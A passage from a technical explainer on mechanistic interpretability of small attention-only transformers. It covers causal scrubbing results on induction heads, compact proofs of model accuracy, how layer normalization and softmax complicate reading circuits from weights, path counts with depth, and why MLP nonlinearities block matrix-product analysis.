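Claude also missed the strongest previous-token head in the Python model, which was in the third layer and had a score of 0.66, because its prior expectations had led it to conclude that such heads must be in the first layer. It still had to guess which of that model's first-layer heads attended exactly one position back. Without the position vectors, it could work out how the heads' preferred distances compared, but not the distances themselves.

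Claude also answered "English" for the training language in all 15 attempts, with a stated confidence of 0.3 to 0.4. It estimated that the Python model used about 75 to 100 directions to tell characters apart, while the other two models used 26 to 38. The higher number fits source code, where more characters are in frequent use, but Claude explained the difference away. It also never considered Japanese in Roman letters. Astra had named all three languages correctly, but on different networks, so the two results don't show whether Claude or Astra is better at reading weights.

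## How much of a small model's behaviour does the account from weights explain?

An account of a small model can succeed by identifying a mechanism the model uses, explaining most of the model's performance, or guaranteeing a level of performance on every possible input. Elhage and colleagues identified such a mechanism when they found that induction heads build their keys from the output of a previous-token head. But the heads might also rely on other information, and neither this finding nor the 2021 ablation of paths shows how much of their usefulness comes from this mechanism.

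### Causal scrubbing

*Causal Scrubbing*, a 2022 series of posts by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, introduced a way to test how much of a network's behaviour an explanation accounts for. An explanation implies that some of the network's internal values don't matter for that behaviour. The researchers replace those values with the ones the network computes on a different, randomly chosen text. If the explanation is right, the network's predictions should stay about as good as before.

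The post *causal scrubbing results on induction heads* applies the test to a two-layer attention-only model with eight heads per layer and layer normalization. The researchers used attention patterns to identify two induction heads and one previous-token head. They measured the model's loss only after tokens for which induction tends to help more than bigram statistics alone. This loss was 0.160, and it rose to 0.213 when they gave the induction heads a different text from the one the rest of the model received. The difference, 0.053, is the induction heads' contribution, and the researchers scored each hypothesis by the share of this contribution that remained after the replacements.

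Their simple hypothesis was the algorithm that completes "the cat sat the", with queries and values built only from token embeddings, and keys only from what the previous-token head copies. To test the claim about queries, they kept the present token's embedding and took everything the first layer had added to it from the other text. This recovered 51% of the difference. Similar replacements recovered 79% for keys and 90% for values, but all three together recovered only 35%, which corresponds to a loss of about 0.194. The researchers then refined the hypothesis five times:

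| Hypothesis | Queries | Keys | Values | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple algorithm | 51% | 79% | 90% | 35% |
| 1. All first-layer heads contribute, through their typical attention to the present or previous token | 76% | 86% | 97% | 62% |
| 2. Queries and keys can use the last three tokens | 87% | 91% | 97% | 76% |
| 3. Four first-layer heads keep their real attention patterns for queries and keys | 98% | 97% | 97% | 91% |
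| 4. As in 2, but for queries, three of those heads always attend to the present token | 97% | 91% | 97% | 86% |
| 5. As in 4, with a rule for when the previous-token head behaves unusually | 97% | 94% | 97% | 89% |

The simple hypothesis had left out most of the first layer. Many first-layer heads attend partly to the current token, so they change its representation in a predictable way before it reaches the second layer. The induction heads also used more than one preceding token to find a match. Elhage and colleagues' corrected composition scores had suggested the same for their own model.

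Three of the first-layer heads attend to every copy of the present token, so at "Democratic" they also attend to all earlier occurrences of "Democratic". In the first layer, this has the same effect as attending to the present token alone, because the copies have the same embedding. The previous-token head sometimes attends further back. In "I've", where the tokenizer split the apostrophe into two tokens, the head at "ve" skips both and attends to "I".

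In every row of the table, the joint share is within two percentage points of the product of the three separate shares. For the simple hypothesis, 0.51 × 0.79 × 0.90 is 0.36. Moderate errors about queries, keys and values therefore combine into a poor account of the whole head.

A higher share doesn't always mean a better explanation, since a hypothesis under which everything matters would recover 100% and explain nothing. The third refinement recovered 91% but left four heads largely unexplained, so the researchers went on to more specific hypotheses that recovered slightly less. The final 89% is a share of what two heads contribute after selected tokens, and the researchers note that the shares are lower when they include all tokens.

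### Failures predicted from the weights

A good account of a model should also predict mistakes that nobody has seen yet. One experimenter tried this with attention-only models of 5,000 to 10,000 parameters. Each training text was a random block of six letters, such as ABCDEF, repeated four times. One model had two layers, and another had a single layer with mixed keys, the modification that lets one layer perform induction.

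In both models, the direct path had an eigenvalue score close to −1, so each letter lowered its own logit. This usually helps, because a random letter follows itself only once in 26 times. The experimenter predicted from the weights that both models would do poorly on blocks with doubled letters, such as AABBCC, although these were valid training texts. The loss rose from 1.40 to 2.31 in the two-layer model and from 1.24 to 2.31 in the other. But the test doesn't isolate the direct path. Doubled letters would also impair a head that matches on one letter, since A is followed once by A and once by B.

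The experimenter also made a prediction about texts unlike any in training, which began with two different blocks, as in XYZRSTABCDEF. The eigenvalues of the query-key circuit and the attention patterns suggested that the two-layer model used K-composition to find the earliest match. It should therefore go back to XYZRST, while the one-layer model should continue with ABCDEF. The losses on the next 12 letters agreed:

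| Model | Text continues with XYZRST | Text continues with ABCDEF |
|---|---|---|
| Two layers | 0.73 | 6.42 |
| One layer with mixed keys | 0.99 | 0.73 |

A uniform guess among 26 letters would have a loss of 3.26, so the two-layer model was confidently wrong when the text continued with ABCDEF. The one-layer model's preference was much weaker. The two models had similar losses on ordinary test sequences, so this difference did not show up there. However, the experimenter relied partly on running the models to make this prediction, and was less sure of the two-layer algorithm than of the one-layer ones.

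### A task with 60 possible inputs

A narrower task allows a more complete account. In indirect object identification, a model must predict which of two names completes a sentence. After "When John and Mary went to the shop, John gave a drink to", the answer is "Mary". Adhikari (2025), in *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers*, removed everything except the names and two marker tokens. The model should output "Mary" after "John Mary John" and "John" after "John Mary Mary". Six names give only 60 possible sequences, and every training batch contained all of them.

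The models had no MLP layers or normalization, and their residual stream had eight dimensions. A model with one layer and one head gave each of the two names a probability of about 50%. It attended to both names about equally and copied both. A one-layer model with two heads of four dimensions each reached perfect accuracy.

The first head attends to the first two names and copies them, and its OV circuit has an eigenvalue score of 1. The second head's output points mostly along the difference between the correct name and the incorrect one. For example, if the first head adds 2 to both names, and the second adds 2 to the correct name and subtracts 2 from the incorrect one, the correct name totals 4 and the incorrect one 0. In the actual model, the two heads' roles overlapped, since the second head also contributed to the sum of the names.

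Adhikari writes that the second head always attends to the repeated name's second occurrence and to the other name. This can't hold for every individual text in a single-layer model, because a key depends only on a name and its position. The ratio of attention on the first name to attention on the second must therefore be the same in "John Mary Mary" as in "John Mary John", even though the other name is John in the first text and Mary in the second.

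The description can still hold on average. Suppose some names attract the head ten times as strongly as others, and the third position multiplies the attraction by four. If we ignore the markers, the attention weights are:

| | Other name | Repeated name, first time | Repeated name, second time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated name attracts more | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.78 |
| Other name attracts more | 0.67 | 0.07 | 0.27 |
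| Average | 0.34 | 0.13 | 0.53 |

On average, the head seems to pick out the other name, although it never compares the names. If we also average over both word orders, the third position gets about half the attention and the first two about a quarter each, which is close to what Adhikari measured. The numbers in the table are invented, but they show how an averaged attention pattern can suggest a mechanism that the weights don't allow.

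Adhikari also trained a model with two layers of one head each, which performed about as well but relied on composition. Subtracting the first layer's output from the second layer's queries reduced accuracy by about 100%, from its values by 93%, and from its keys by only 27%, even though the keys matter most in the usual induction head.

*Formally Verified Autoresearch for Analyzing the Expressivity of Multi-Head Attention* (2026) studies how many heads a one-layer attention-only model needs to compute yes-or-no functions of bits, with proofs checked by the software Lean. Each head contributes a fraction whose numerator and denominator are linear in the bits. If we put the fractions of h heads over a common denominator, which is positive, the sign of the output is the sign of a polynomial of degree at most h. A function therefore needs at least as many heads as its threshold degree, the lowest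 degree of a polynomial whose sign computes it. Deciding whether n bits contain an odd number of ones has threshold degree n, so it takes at least n heads. Such results limit what a model can compute with any choice of weights, but we can't use them to determine how accurate a trained model is.

### Turning circuits into proofs

Running all 60 inputs proves how accurate Adhikari's models are, but this becomes impractical as the number of inputs grows. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) asked whether understanding the weights can replace most of the runs. They trained 151 attention-only models, each with one layer and one head, to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. On average, the models were correct on 99.92% of the 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) possible sequences.

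These models keep position vectors in the residual stream, so the path expansion gives five tables: a token table and a position table for the query-key circuit, the same two for the output-value circuit, and the direct path. The position tables and the direct path turned out to matter very little. The token tables showed two simple rules:

- The attention score rises by about 1.24 from one number to the next, almost regardless of the number at the destination. Each number therefore gets about 3.4 times as much attention as the number just below it.
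- The head copies what it attends to. For all but the smallest numbers, the largest entry is on the diagonal.

If the sequence contains 41 once and 40 three times, 41 still gets 53% of the attention, so the model outputs 41. This argument uses typical values, but a proof must cover every deviation from them. Gross and colleagues wrote programs that take a model's weights and compute a lower bound on its accuracy. They proved that each program's bound is valid for any model with this architecture. The length of the proof is roughly the number of operations in the calculation.

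The most successful shortcut uses the separation between the two circuits. Fix a sequence and one wrong answer. Let w_i be the exponential of the attention score at position i. Let v_i be how much more attending there raises the wrong answer's logit than the right one's, and let c be the same difference for the direct path. The right answer beats the wrong one if

Σ_i w_i v_i / Σ_i w_i + c < 0

Multiplying by the positive sum of the w_i turns this into

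Σ_i w_i (v_i + c) < 0

If we ignore the small position terms and hold fixed the last number in the sequence, which supplies the query, each term of the second sum depends on only one source number. For example, the sum for 12, 30, 41, 5 is exactly the average of the sums for 12, 12, 41, 5 and 30, 30, 41, 5. If the model is right on both of those, it must be right on the original, so it is enough to check sequences with at most three different numbers: the largest, the last and one other. This reduces the number of cases from 64⁴ to roughly 64³. The program assumes the least favourable order for the position terms.

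Shorter proofs use more of the interpretation. Because attention grows with the size of the number, a program can treat all numbers well below the largest as one group and assume the worst output from that group. It can also replace the query-key table with its strongest singular pattern, plus a limit on the error. The average results for the 151 models were:

| Proof | Approximate operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
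|---|---|---|
| Run every sequence | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Check sequences with at most three different numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Group the small numbers | 2 million | 70.2% |
| Also approximate the query-key table by one pattern | 4 million | 67.5% |
| Also avoid multiplying out the query-key error | 2 million | 31.6% |

The models are equally accurate in every row, and only the accuracy that can be proved falls. Proofs that need less computation become more useful as sequences get longer. For the task of finding the largest of 20 numbers, running the model on every sequence would take about 2¹⁴⁸ operations, whereas the three-number method guaranteed 88.4% accuracy in under two minutes. The guarantees assume exact arithmetic, and Gross and colleagues left the effect of computer rounding to future work.

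### Why small remainders weaken the guarantee

The query-key table is almost a single pattern. Its largest singular value is about 7,800 on average, and the next is about 13. Since the table is a product of four matrices (the embedding twice, the query weights and the key weights), a program can save computation by splitting each matrix into its main patterns and a remainder. The remainders look like random noise, and it is difficult to bound the effect of their product without calculating it.

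In the model that Gross and colleagues examined most closely, this product changes the difference between two scores for the same destination by less than 1.85. The scores of neighbouring numbers differ by about 7, so the error is harmless. But calculating the 1.85 requires the multiplication that the proof is meant to avoid. Multiplying the largest singular values of the four remainders instead gives a limit of about 43, which would let a number outscore one that is six higher. Using Frobenius norms gives 2,732, several times the whole range of scores for the numbers 0 to 63.

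These limits are so loose because they are calculated as if each matrix stretched most in the same direction as the next. Suppose one matrix doubles the first coordinate and sets the second to zero, and another triples the second and sets the first to zero. Their product is zero, but the product of their largest singular values is 6. A proof has to allow for the worst alignment unless it shows that the remainders don't line up.

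Gross and colleagues reduced the limit from 43 to 5.67 with a method that still multiplies some of the matrices. The version that multiplies none of them gave a limit of 97 and produced the 31.6% in the table. They suspect that there is often no short explanation for why noise doesn't accumulate in a network, and suggest replacing worst-case guarantees with estimates for the typical case.

The guarantee can also measure how good the explanation is. When Gross and colleagues compared proofs of the same type, models whose query-key table was closer to a single pattern had tighter guarantees. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends compact proofs for evaluating explanations because they favour ones that are both accurate and simple. By this measure, the copying in the output-value circuit remained poorly understood, because Gross and colleagues could see that the table copied but found no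 efficient way to verify this without multiplying the table out.

### Proofs for larger networks

*Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2025) extended the approach to networks with one hidden layer that learn the operation of a finite group, such as combining two permutations. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) reports that a more detailed explanation gave a tighter guarantee for a proof of the same length.

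That paper tries to remove the need to write a new proof by hand for each model. It shows how to turn any crosscoder into a proof about the model the crosscoder describes. A crosscoder is a separate network that learns to describe the activity in many layers with one shared list of features. With current crosscoders, the errors are too large for the proof to guarantee anything useful about a full model, even a 33-million-parameter one that writes children's stories. The paper obtains meaningful bounds only within single MLP layers.

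Somani (2026) makes a narrower claim in *Towards Verifiable Transformers*. In a model with about 8,000 parameters, an automated solver verified small circuits that choose the right closing quotation mark or bracket, on all 128 inputs of each task. The solver checked whether each connection was necessary and whether small disturbances could change the answer.

At the size of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, Somani had to change the model before the solver could verify a circuit. He replaced softmax with a function easier to analyse, removed layer normalization, and substituted short programs for learned attention patterns. The resulting three-connection circuit for quotation marks passed every check on 1,280 fixed prompts, but the proof applies to the rebuilt circuit, not the original model. For brackets, Somani had to keep all 144 attention heads for a circuit to match the required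 answers exactly.

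## Why do softmax, layer normalization and depth limit the method?

Somani had to remove softmax and layer normalization from a GPT-2-sized model. Both make part of the calculation depend on the text, so no fixed matrix can represent them. Depth is a separate problem because each added layer multiplies the number of paths from input to output. All three problems arise even in attention-only models, and MLP layers add others.

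### From scores to attention

The QK circuit gives a source token's score, but the share of attention the token gets also depends on the other tokens in the text. Suppose one source has a score of 3 and all the others have 0. The exponential of 3 is about 20.1 and the exponential of 0 is 1. With 9 other tokens, the source gets 20.1/29.1, or 0.69 of the attention. With 999, it gets 20.1/1,019.1, or 0.02. If the source's OV entry for some output token is 5, the head adds about 3.5 to that output token's logit in the short text and 0.1 in the long one.

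The weights do limit how a head can distribute its attention. The 2021 models accept at most 2,048 tokens, so a source that scores about 7.6 higher than every possible alternative gets at least half the attention in any text. With a margin of 3, the guaranteed share is only about 1%. A head with large margins, such as a strict previous-token head, is therefore much easier to read from its weights than a head with small ones.

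Comparing QK entries across destination tokens runs into the same problem. An obvious remedy is to subtract each destination's average score, but the right average depends on the text. Take these scores:

| Destination | "keep" | "the" | all other tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| "in" | 5 | 4 | 0 |
| "at" | 3 | 0 | 0 |

If a text contains "keep" and 20 other tokens, "in" gives "keep" 0.88 of its attention and "at" gives it 0.50. If ten of those 20 tokens are "the", the share from "in" drops to 0.21, while the share from "at" stays at 0.50. An average over the whole vocabulary would barely reflect the effect of "the", because it is only one of 50,000 entries, even though it is one of the most common words in English.

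Freezing the attention patterns makes the rest of the calculation linear. But the patterns come from running the model on a text, and the resulting formula holds only for those patterns. In a second layer, even the attention scores depend on where the first-layer heads attended, unless those heads attend by position alone.

### What folds into the weights and what does not

Layer normalization takes a stream vector x with d entries and returns

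LN(x) = γ ⊙ (x − μ)/σ + β

Here μ is the average of the entries and σ is their standard deviation. The gain γ and the bias β are learned vectors, and ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. Let W be the matrix that reads the result. Subtracting the mean is the same as multiplying x by the fixed matrix C = I − 11^T/d, where 1 is a column of ones. Applying the gain is the same as multiplying by a diagonal matrix G. So

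W · LN(x) = (1/σ) · (W G C) x + Wβ

The product W G C is a fixed matrix and Wβ is a fixed vector, so the centring, gain and bias all fold into the weights, and only the division by σ remains.

Centring can also be moved into the layers that write to the stream. If each of these layers writes a vector whose entries average zero, the stream's entries also average zero and need no further centring. *Enjoy Your Layer Normalization with the Computational Efficiency of RMSNorm* (2026) identifies which network designs allow this and shows that the model stays equivalent during and after training. RMSNorm, a common alternative to layer normalization, omits the centring but still divides by a scale that depends on the input.

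Batch normalization would fold completely into the adjacent weights, because after training it uses a fixed mean and scale. Elhage and colleagues therefore suggested training future models with it, though it tends to perform worse in language models.

The scale σ depends on everything in the stream, including parts that the next layer does not read. Suppose the token embedding contributes (1, −1, 0, 0), a head adds (0, 0, a, −a), and the next layer reads only the first coordinate after normalization. With a = 1, σ is 1 and the layer reads 1. With a = 7, σ is 5 and the layer reads 0.2, so the head has reduced the embedding's effect by a factor of five without writing to the first coordinate.

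All the paths that go through the same normalization at the same position share its factor, so their relative sizes survive. This is why the problem is mild in a one-layer model. With normalized embeddings, only the final normalization remains, and it scales all the logit contributions equally. In a deeper model, paths pass through different normalizations. Suppose the weights along a path through a head in layer 2 multiply to 6, and those along a path through a head in layer 8 multiply to 9:

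| | σ before layer 2 | σ before layer 8 | Path through layer 2 | Path through layer 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First text | 1 | 3 | 6 | 3 |
| Second text | 4 | 2 | 1.5 | 4.5 |

The final normalization divides the outputs of both paths by the same number. Which path is larger depends on the text, so no ranking from the weights alone can be right for every text. Elhage and colleagues called this the main drawback of how they handled normalization.

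Layer normalization divides each attention score by two scales, σ_i for the query and σ_j for the key. Ignoring biases, the score becomes x_i^T W_QK x_j / (σ_i σ_j), where W_QK is computed from the folded matrices. A large σ_i brings all of a destination's scores closer together, which spreads its attention more evenly. Differences in σ_j can change the order of the sources. For example, if two sources have unscaled scores of 6 and 4 and scales of 3 and 1, dividing by σ_j gives 2 and 4.

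Researchers often run the model, record layer normalization's scale σ, and treat it as a constant. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) measured the resulting error in GPT-2 Small. It estimated each attention head's direct effect on the logit of the correct next token in two ways. The first multiplied the head's output by the unembedding, using the recorded scale. The second subtracted the head's output from the final residual stream and let the normalization recompute its scale. Over 1,000 sequences, the average difference between the two estimates was 49% of the average effect. Someone who works only from the weights can't use even this approximation, because recording σ requires running the model.

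### Removing normalization from trained models

Since σ is the only obstacle, one can try to replace it with a constant. *You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning* (Heimersheim, 2024) notes that σ varies little from text to text, except at the first token and at tokens that mark the end of a text. But when every σ in GPT-2 Small was fixed at once, the model's loss stayed far above 20 or became undefined. A uniform guess over the vocabulary would have a loss of about 10.8.

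Heimersheim succeeded by fixing the scales one at a time and training the model a little after each change. He started with the inputs to the MLP layers, then moved to the queries and keys, the values, and finally the normalization before the unembedding. He kept a separate constant for the first token and the end-of-text tokens until near the end. This took about 500 million tokens and two hours on one GPU. The loss was 3.000, compared with 2.966 for a model that had similar extra training but kept its normalization.

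Baroni and colleagues extended this to all four sizes of GPT-2, up to 1.5 billion parameters. They added a penalty during training that kept σ similar at every position. The losses on held-out web text, after equal amounts of extra training, were:

| Model | With normalization | Without |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 3.013 | 3.080 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 2.739 | 2.764 |
| GPT-2 Large | 2.624 | 2.638 |
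| GPT-2 XL | 2.480 | 2.505 |

Longer training did not close the gap. In the converted GPT-2 Small, the error in the direct effects of heads fell from 49% to zero, because the final residual stream now maps linearly to the logits. But attribution patching, which uses gradients to estimate the effect of replacing an internal value, did not become more accurate, and Baroni and colleagues infer that its errors come from other nonlinear parts of the network.

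Kanavalau, Amo Alonso and Lall (2026), in *Gated Normalization Removal and Scale Anchoring in Pre-Norm Transformers*, removed normalization gradually during the original training. Each layer used a mixture of the normalized vector and a fixed rescaling, and the share of the normalized vector fell smoothly from one to zero. In models of 1 to 30 million parameters trained on children's stories, removing all normalization inside the network raised the loss by about 0.7% to 1.5%.

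The final normalization was harder to remove because it keeps the logits from depending on the length of the last stream vector. Without it, doubling the vector doubles the logits, which lowers the loss whenever the model already favours the right token. For example, if the right token's logit leads its only rival's by 2, its probability is 0.88, and doubling the lead to 4 raises the probability to 0.98. Training therefore keeps increasing the logits. Kanavalau and colleagues countered this by penalizing vectors whose scale strayed from a fixed target.

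After Somani replaced all 25 normalizations in his model with fixed maps, the loss was only 0.0087 higher. Multiplying these maps into the neighbouring weights changed no logit by more than 0.00007, so the folding itself was exact for practical purposes.

A converted model still differs from the original. The converted models of Baroni and colleagues were overconfident. The converted GPT-2 XL had a median loss close to the original's on one large text collection, but its average loss was 130 because a very small number of samples had extremely high losses. In GPT-2 Medium, certain neurons had regulated the model's confidence by changing the final scale, and they had no effect after the conversion. The vector at the first position grew to a length of about 3,600 in the original but stayed between about 300 and 500 in the converted model. Heimersheim left open whether findings about a converted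 model would apply to the original.

### Reading induction circuits after the conversion

*Induction in Both Directions*, the July 2026 study of masked diffusion language models, used this conversion to read circuits from small attention-only networks. The researchers trained the models with layer normalization, then replaced each σ with a constant measured on training data, folded the result into the weights and briefly trained the models again. The two-layer models had a perplexity (the exponential of the loss) of 117.5 before the conversion and 117.2 after.

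Induction itself changed more. In the two-layer models, a repeated sequence raised the log-probability of the correct hidden token by 3.67, down from 4.13. In the three-layer models, this gain rose from 4.47 to 4.64, though the change is small compared with the variation between training runs.

With no σ left, the score of a second-layer head is an exact sum. The head reads a stream containing a token embedding, a position vector and the outputs of 16 first-layer heads, so the query and the key each have 18 components. The score therefore has 18 × 18 = 324 terms. In each of the selected induction heads, a single term dominated.

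The researchers needed more than the weights to find those heads. They chose the induction heads by their attention patterns, and found the important first-layer heads by replacing each head's output with its average and measuring how much worse the model performed. In the two-layer models, replacing the main previous-token head reduced the gain by 2.1 to 2.5. The score terms also depend on the text, because they contain the outputs of first-layer heads, which vary with where those heads attend. The copying table can be computed from the weights alone. The researchers leave open whether the same mechanism operates in the original models, with their normalization intact.

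### Counting the routes

In an attention-only model with 12 heads per layer, a route to the logits can pass through one of the heads at each layer or skip the layer, so a model with L layers has 13^L routes. A two-layer model has 169 routes, and a twelve-layer model has about 2.3 × 10^13, three-quarters of which pass through 11 or 12 heads.

The attention scores have even more terms than the logits. A head in the twelfth layer reads a stream with 13^11 terms, about 1.8 trillion. Its score multiplies every term on the query side by every term on the key side, giving about 3 × 10^24 terms. At a million terms per second, computing the logits would take about nine months, and computing that one score would take 100 billion years. Each term is a token table with 2.5 billion entries, and its effect depends on the attention patterns along the route.

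*Attention is Not All You Need* (2021) derived the same decomposition into paths a few months before Elhage and colleagues, to study what deep attention networks can express. It showed that pure attention "loses rank doubly exponentially with depth", which means that the vectors at different positions quickly become alike. Skip connections and MLP layers counteract this. The result gives some reason to expect the longest paths, which skip almost no layers, to contribute little, but it does not measure how much any path contributes to a trained model's predictions.

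### Virtual attention heads

A route through two or more heads acts as a virtual attention head. Suppose a head g attends from the last word of a sentence to its verb with weight 0.8, and an earlier head h attends from the verb to its subject with weight 0.9. Together they carry information from the subject to the last word with weight 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. The remaining 0.28 belongs to routes that start at other tokens or pass through other positions, so the virtual head's attention weights still sum to one. Its OV table is a product of the model's weight matrices, but its attention pattern is a product of the two heads' patterns, which depend on the text.

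Virtual heads contributed little in the two-layer model of 2021, but as layers are added, their number grows much faster than the number of ordinary heads. A model with twelve layers and twelve heads per layer has 144 ordinary heads, 9,504 virtual heads made of two heads, and 380,160 made of three. Elhage and colleagues speculated that virtual heads might matter more in large models. Virtual heads might also suit small tasks, such as passing on whether a text is in the past or present tense, which needs far fewer than the 64 dimensions an ordinary head has for moving information.

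At least one virtual head has a known function in a larger model. *Talking Heads* (2024) describes it as part of the circuit that GPT-2 Small uses for indirect object identification, the task with John and Mary. A head in layer 3 attends from the second "John" to the first and writes information about the repetition at the second. A head in layer 7 reads that information into its values and moves it to a later position. This changes the queries of later heads, which then avoid "John" and copy "Mary". Researchers found this circuit by running the model on sentences from this task.

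### Can most of the terms be ignored?

The number of terms would matter less if nearly all of them were negligible. Some evidence for this comes from other deep networks that add each layer's output to a running vector. Veit, Wilber and Belongie (2016), in *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks*, found experimentally that in a 110-layer network, most of the gradient during training came from paths only 10 to 34 layers deep. However, the paths that drive training may not be the ones a finished language model uses.

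Small weights don't prove that the terms are negligible, because there are so many terms. Suppose each head in the twelve-layer model can change some logit by at most 0.1, and each pair of heads by at most 0.01. The 144 single heads together can then change it by at most 14.4, and the 9,504 pairs by at most 95. If every term had its maximum size and a random sign, the typical totals would be about 1.2 for the single heads and 1.0 for the pairs. The pairs could therefore have a much larger total effect than the single heads, a similar one, or none, depending on how their contributions add up in a given text.

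Softmax can also make a modest term more important than it looks. In the masked diffusion models, some first-layer heads attended two positions away instead of one. Replacing one of them with its average reduced the gain from repetition by only 0.4 to 0.7. Yet extending the matching context from one token on each side to two raised the gain from 2.28 to 4.29. The extra matches concentrated the induction heads' attention on the right source.

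Adhikari's tiny two-layer model had one head per layer and so only four routes to the logits, but it still took ablations to establish which kinds of composition its predictions relied on.

Adding up many routes is easier than examining them one by one. *Transforming Rank* (2026) groups the paths through a residual network by the number of blocks they pass through. Let S_k^(m) be the sum of all the paths through exactly k of the first m blocks, and let J_m be the effect of block m. A path either skips block m or passes through it, so

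S_k^(m) = S_k^(m−1) + J_m S_{k−1}^(m−1)

If two blocks multiply their input by 2 and 3, the paths through zero, one and two blocks sum to 1, 5 and 6. The total is 12, which equals (1 + 2)(1 + 3). If we treat each layer as one block, a twelve-layer network has 4,096 paths, and this method needs at most 78 matrix products to compute the sum for every path length. But each J_m is a derivative at a particular input, so we have to run the network on that input first. The sums also don't show which paths mattered and which cancelled.

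In *Jet Expansions of Residual Computation*, Chen, Xu and colleagues (2024) try to analyze a network without running it on data. They split the network into paths, even where its blocks are nonlinear, and collect whatever the paths miss in a remainder. The simplest version applies a nonlinear block to each incoming path separately and takes a weighted average of the results. Suppose the block squares its input and the two paths bring 1 and 2. The true output is (1 + 2)² = 9, but the equally weighted average of 1² and 2² is 2.5, which leaves a remainder of 6.5. Part of the true output comes from multiplying the two paths together, so it can't be assigned to either path alone.

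More elaborate versions use higher-order approximations of each block. For short paths, Chen and colleagues can evaluate the result for every token or short combination of tokens in the vocabulary, without any text. They caution that the remainder does not generally vanish as the order rises, and that the expansion rewrites the network rather than approximating it. In some experiments, the expanded logits pointed in nearly the same direction as the original ones, but checking this for a given model requires running it and comparing the two sets of logits.

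## Why do MLP layers stop the matrix products?

In a full language model, an MLP layer follows each attention layer. At each position, it multiplies the residual stream by an input matrix W_in, applies a nonlinear function to each resulting number, multiplies the outputs by a matrix W_out, and adds the result back to the stream. Each output of the nonlinear function is the activation of one neuron. An MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, such as 3,072 neurons for a 768-dimensional stream. Path expansion needs linear layers, and the nonlinear function keeps an MLP layer from being linear even when the attention patterns are held fixed.

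### Where the products still work

Elhage and colleagues showed that the matrix products still reach the neurons from either side. Take a model with one attention layer followed by one MLP layer, without normalization or biases. Before the nonlinear function, the neurons at position i receive

pre_i = W_in W_E t_i + Σ_h Σ_j A^h_ij (W_in W_OV^h W_E) t_j

The input to each MLP neuron follows the formula for the logits of a one-layer model, with W_in in place of W_U. The table W_in W_E gives the direct effect of each token on each neuron, and W_in W_OV^h W_E gives the effect of a token that head h attends to. Suppose "bank" adds 0.5 to a neuron directly, and a head gives weight 0.8 to an earlier "river", whose entry for that neuron in the head's table is 2. The neuron then receives 0.5 + 0.8 × 2 = 2.1. Elhage and colleagues compare this neuron, which has a separate set of weights for each head,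 to a neuron in an image network, which has a separate set for each relative position.

On the other side, the last MLP layer of any network adds to the logits

W_U W_out act_i

where act_i is the list of activations after the nonlinear function. The table W_U W_out has a column for each neuron and a row for each output token. If a neuron's activation is 2 and its entry for "flooded" is 0.4, it adds 0.8 to that logit, apart from the scaling by the final normalization.

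### A neuron that needs two inputs

The nonlinear function prevents us from joining the two tables into one. Let a be 1 if the present token is "bank" and 0 otherwise, and let b be 1 if a head has found "river" earlier in the text. A neuron computes max(0, a + b − 1):

| a ("bank") | b ("river") | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

The neuron activates when "bank" and "river" are both present, but not when only one of them is. No sum of separate effects can reproduce this. Suppose the output were f(a) + g(b) for some functions f and g. The output is 0 in the first three rows, so f(0) + g(0), f(1) + g(0) and f(0) + g(1) are all zero. Adding the second and third and subtracting the first gives f(1) + g(1) = 0, but the output in the last row is 1.

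The function max(0, x) is known as ReLU. Elhage and colleagues discuss GeLU, a smoothed version, which causes the same difficulty.

We can run the model, record which neurons are active and hold that fixed, as we did for attention, but this works less well for MLP layers. An active neuron computes a + b − 1, which splits into a term for "bank", a term for "river" and a constant. When both words are present, the output is 1, and this split credits each word with all of it, although neither word produces any output alone. The formula is also wrong for other texts. For example, when neither word is present, it gives −1, while the neuron outputs 0.

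### Later layers inherit the problem

The neuron adds its output to the stream, where every later layer can read it. Let n_j be its activation at position j and w its column of W_out, so that the stream at j contains n_j w. A later head at position i then has a term in its attention score of

n_j · (x_i^T W_QK w)

If the factor in brackets is 5, the head's score for position j rises by 5 when "bank" and "river" are both present and doesn't change when only one is. If nine other sources each have a score of 0, position j gets 94% of the attention when both words are present and 10% when only one is. A QK table that relates tokens to tokens cannot contain this rule, because each entry describes only one source token.

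We can still multiply matrices between one nonlinear step and the next. If W_out belongs to an early MLP layer and W_in to a later one, W_in W_out gives the direct effect of each early neuron on each later one. Elhage and colleagues call such products virtual weights. In a model with 12 layers of 3,072 neurons, they include about 620 million direct connections between neurons in different layers, not counting routes through attention heads. The number of routes also grows with depth in attention-only models, but every route there begins and ends at tokens, which we can already identify. To interpret a virtual weight between two neurons, we first have to know what the neurons represent.

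### The embedding is no longer the right dictionary

MLP layers also change the vectors that later heads read. The 2021 tables use W_E as a dictionary, which assumes that a head attending to "keep" reads something close to the embedding of "keep". In notes Anthropic published in July 2025, Chris Olah, who led the 2021 project, explained why this worked. The embeddings list simple features for very early layers, one for each token, and the unembeddings list features for very late layers that make the model output a given token. The two matrices are therefore especially useful as dictionaries for small models.

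Olah also restated the earlier results without tying them to tokens. For any property X that a model can represent, prev(X) means that the previous token had X, and say(X) means that the model should produce an output with X. A copying head turns X into say(X), and a previous-token head turns X into prev(X). An induction head matches X at the destination with prev(X) at the source. The table W_U W_OV W_E covers only the case where X is a token, but a head in the middle of a large model may copy a property that no single token expresses.

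MLP layers might even erase the embedding. Elhage and colleagues saw hints of this in neurons whose output weights point almost opposite to their input weights. These neurons may remove from the stream what they read. For example, suppose the stream has two dimensions, a token has the embedding (1, 0), and a neuron reads the first coordinate and adds (−1, 2) to the stream. The stream becomes (0, 2). A later head that reads only the second coordinate receives 2, but a table built from the embedding would show that the head receives nothing from this token.

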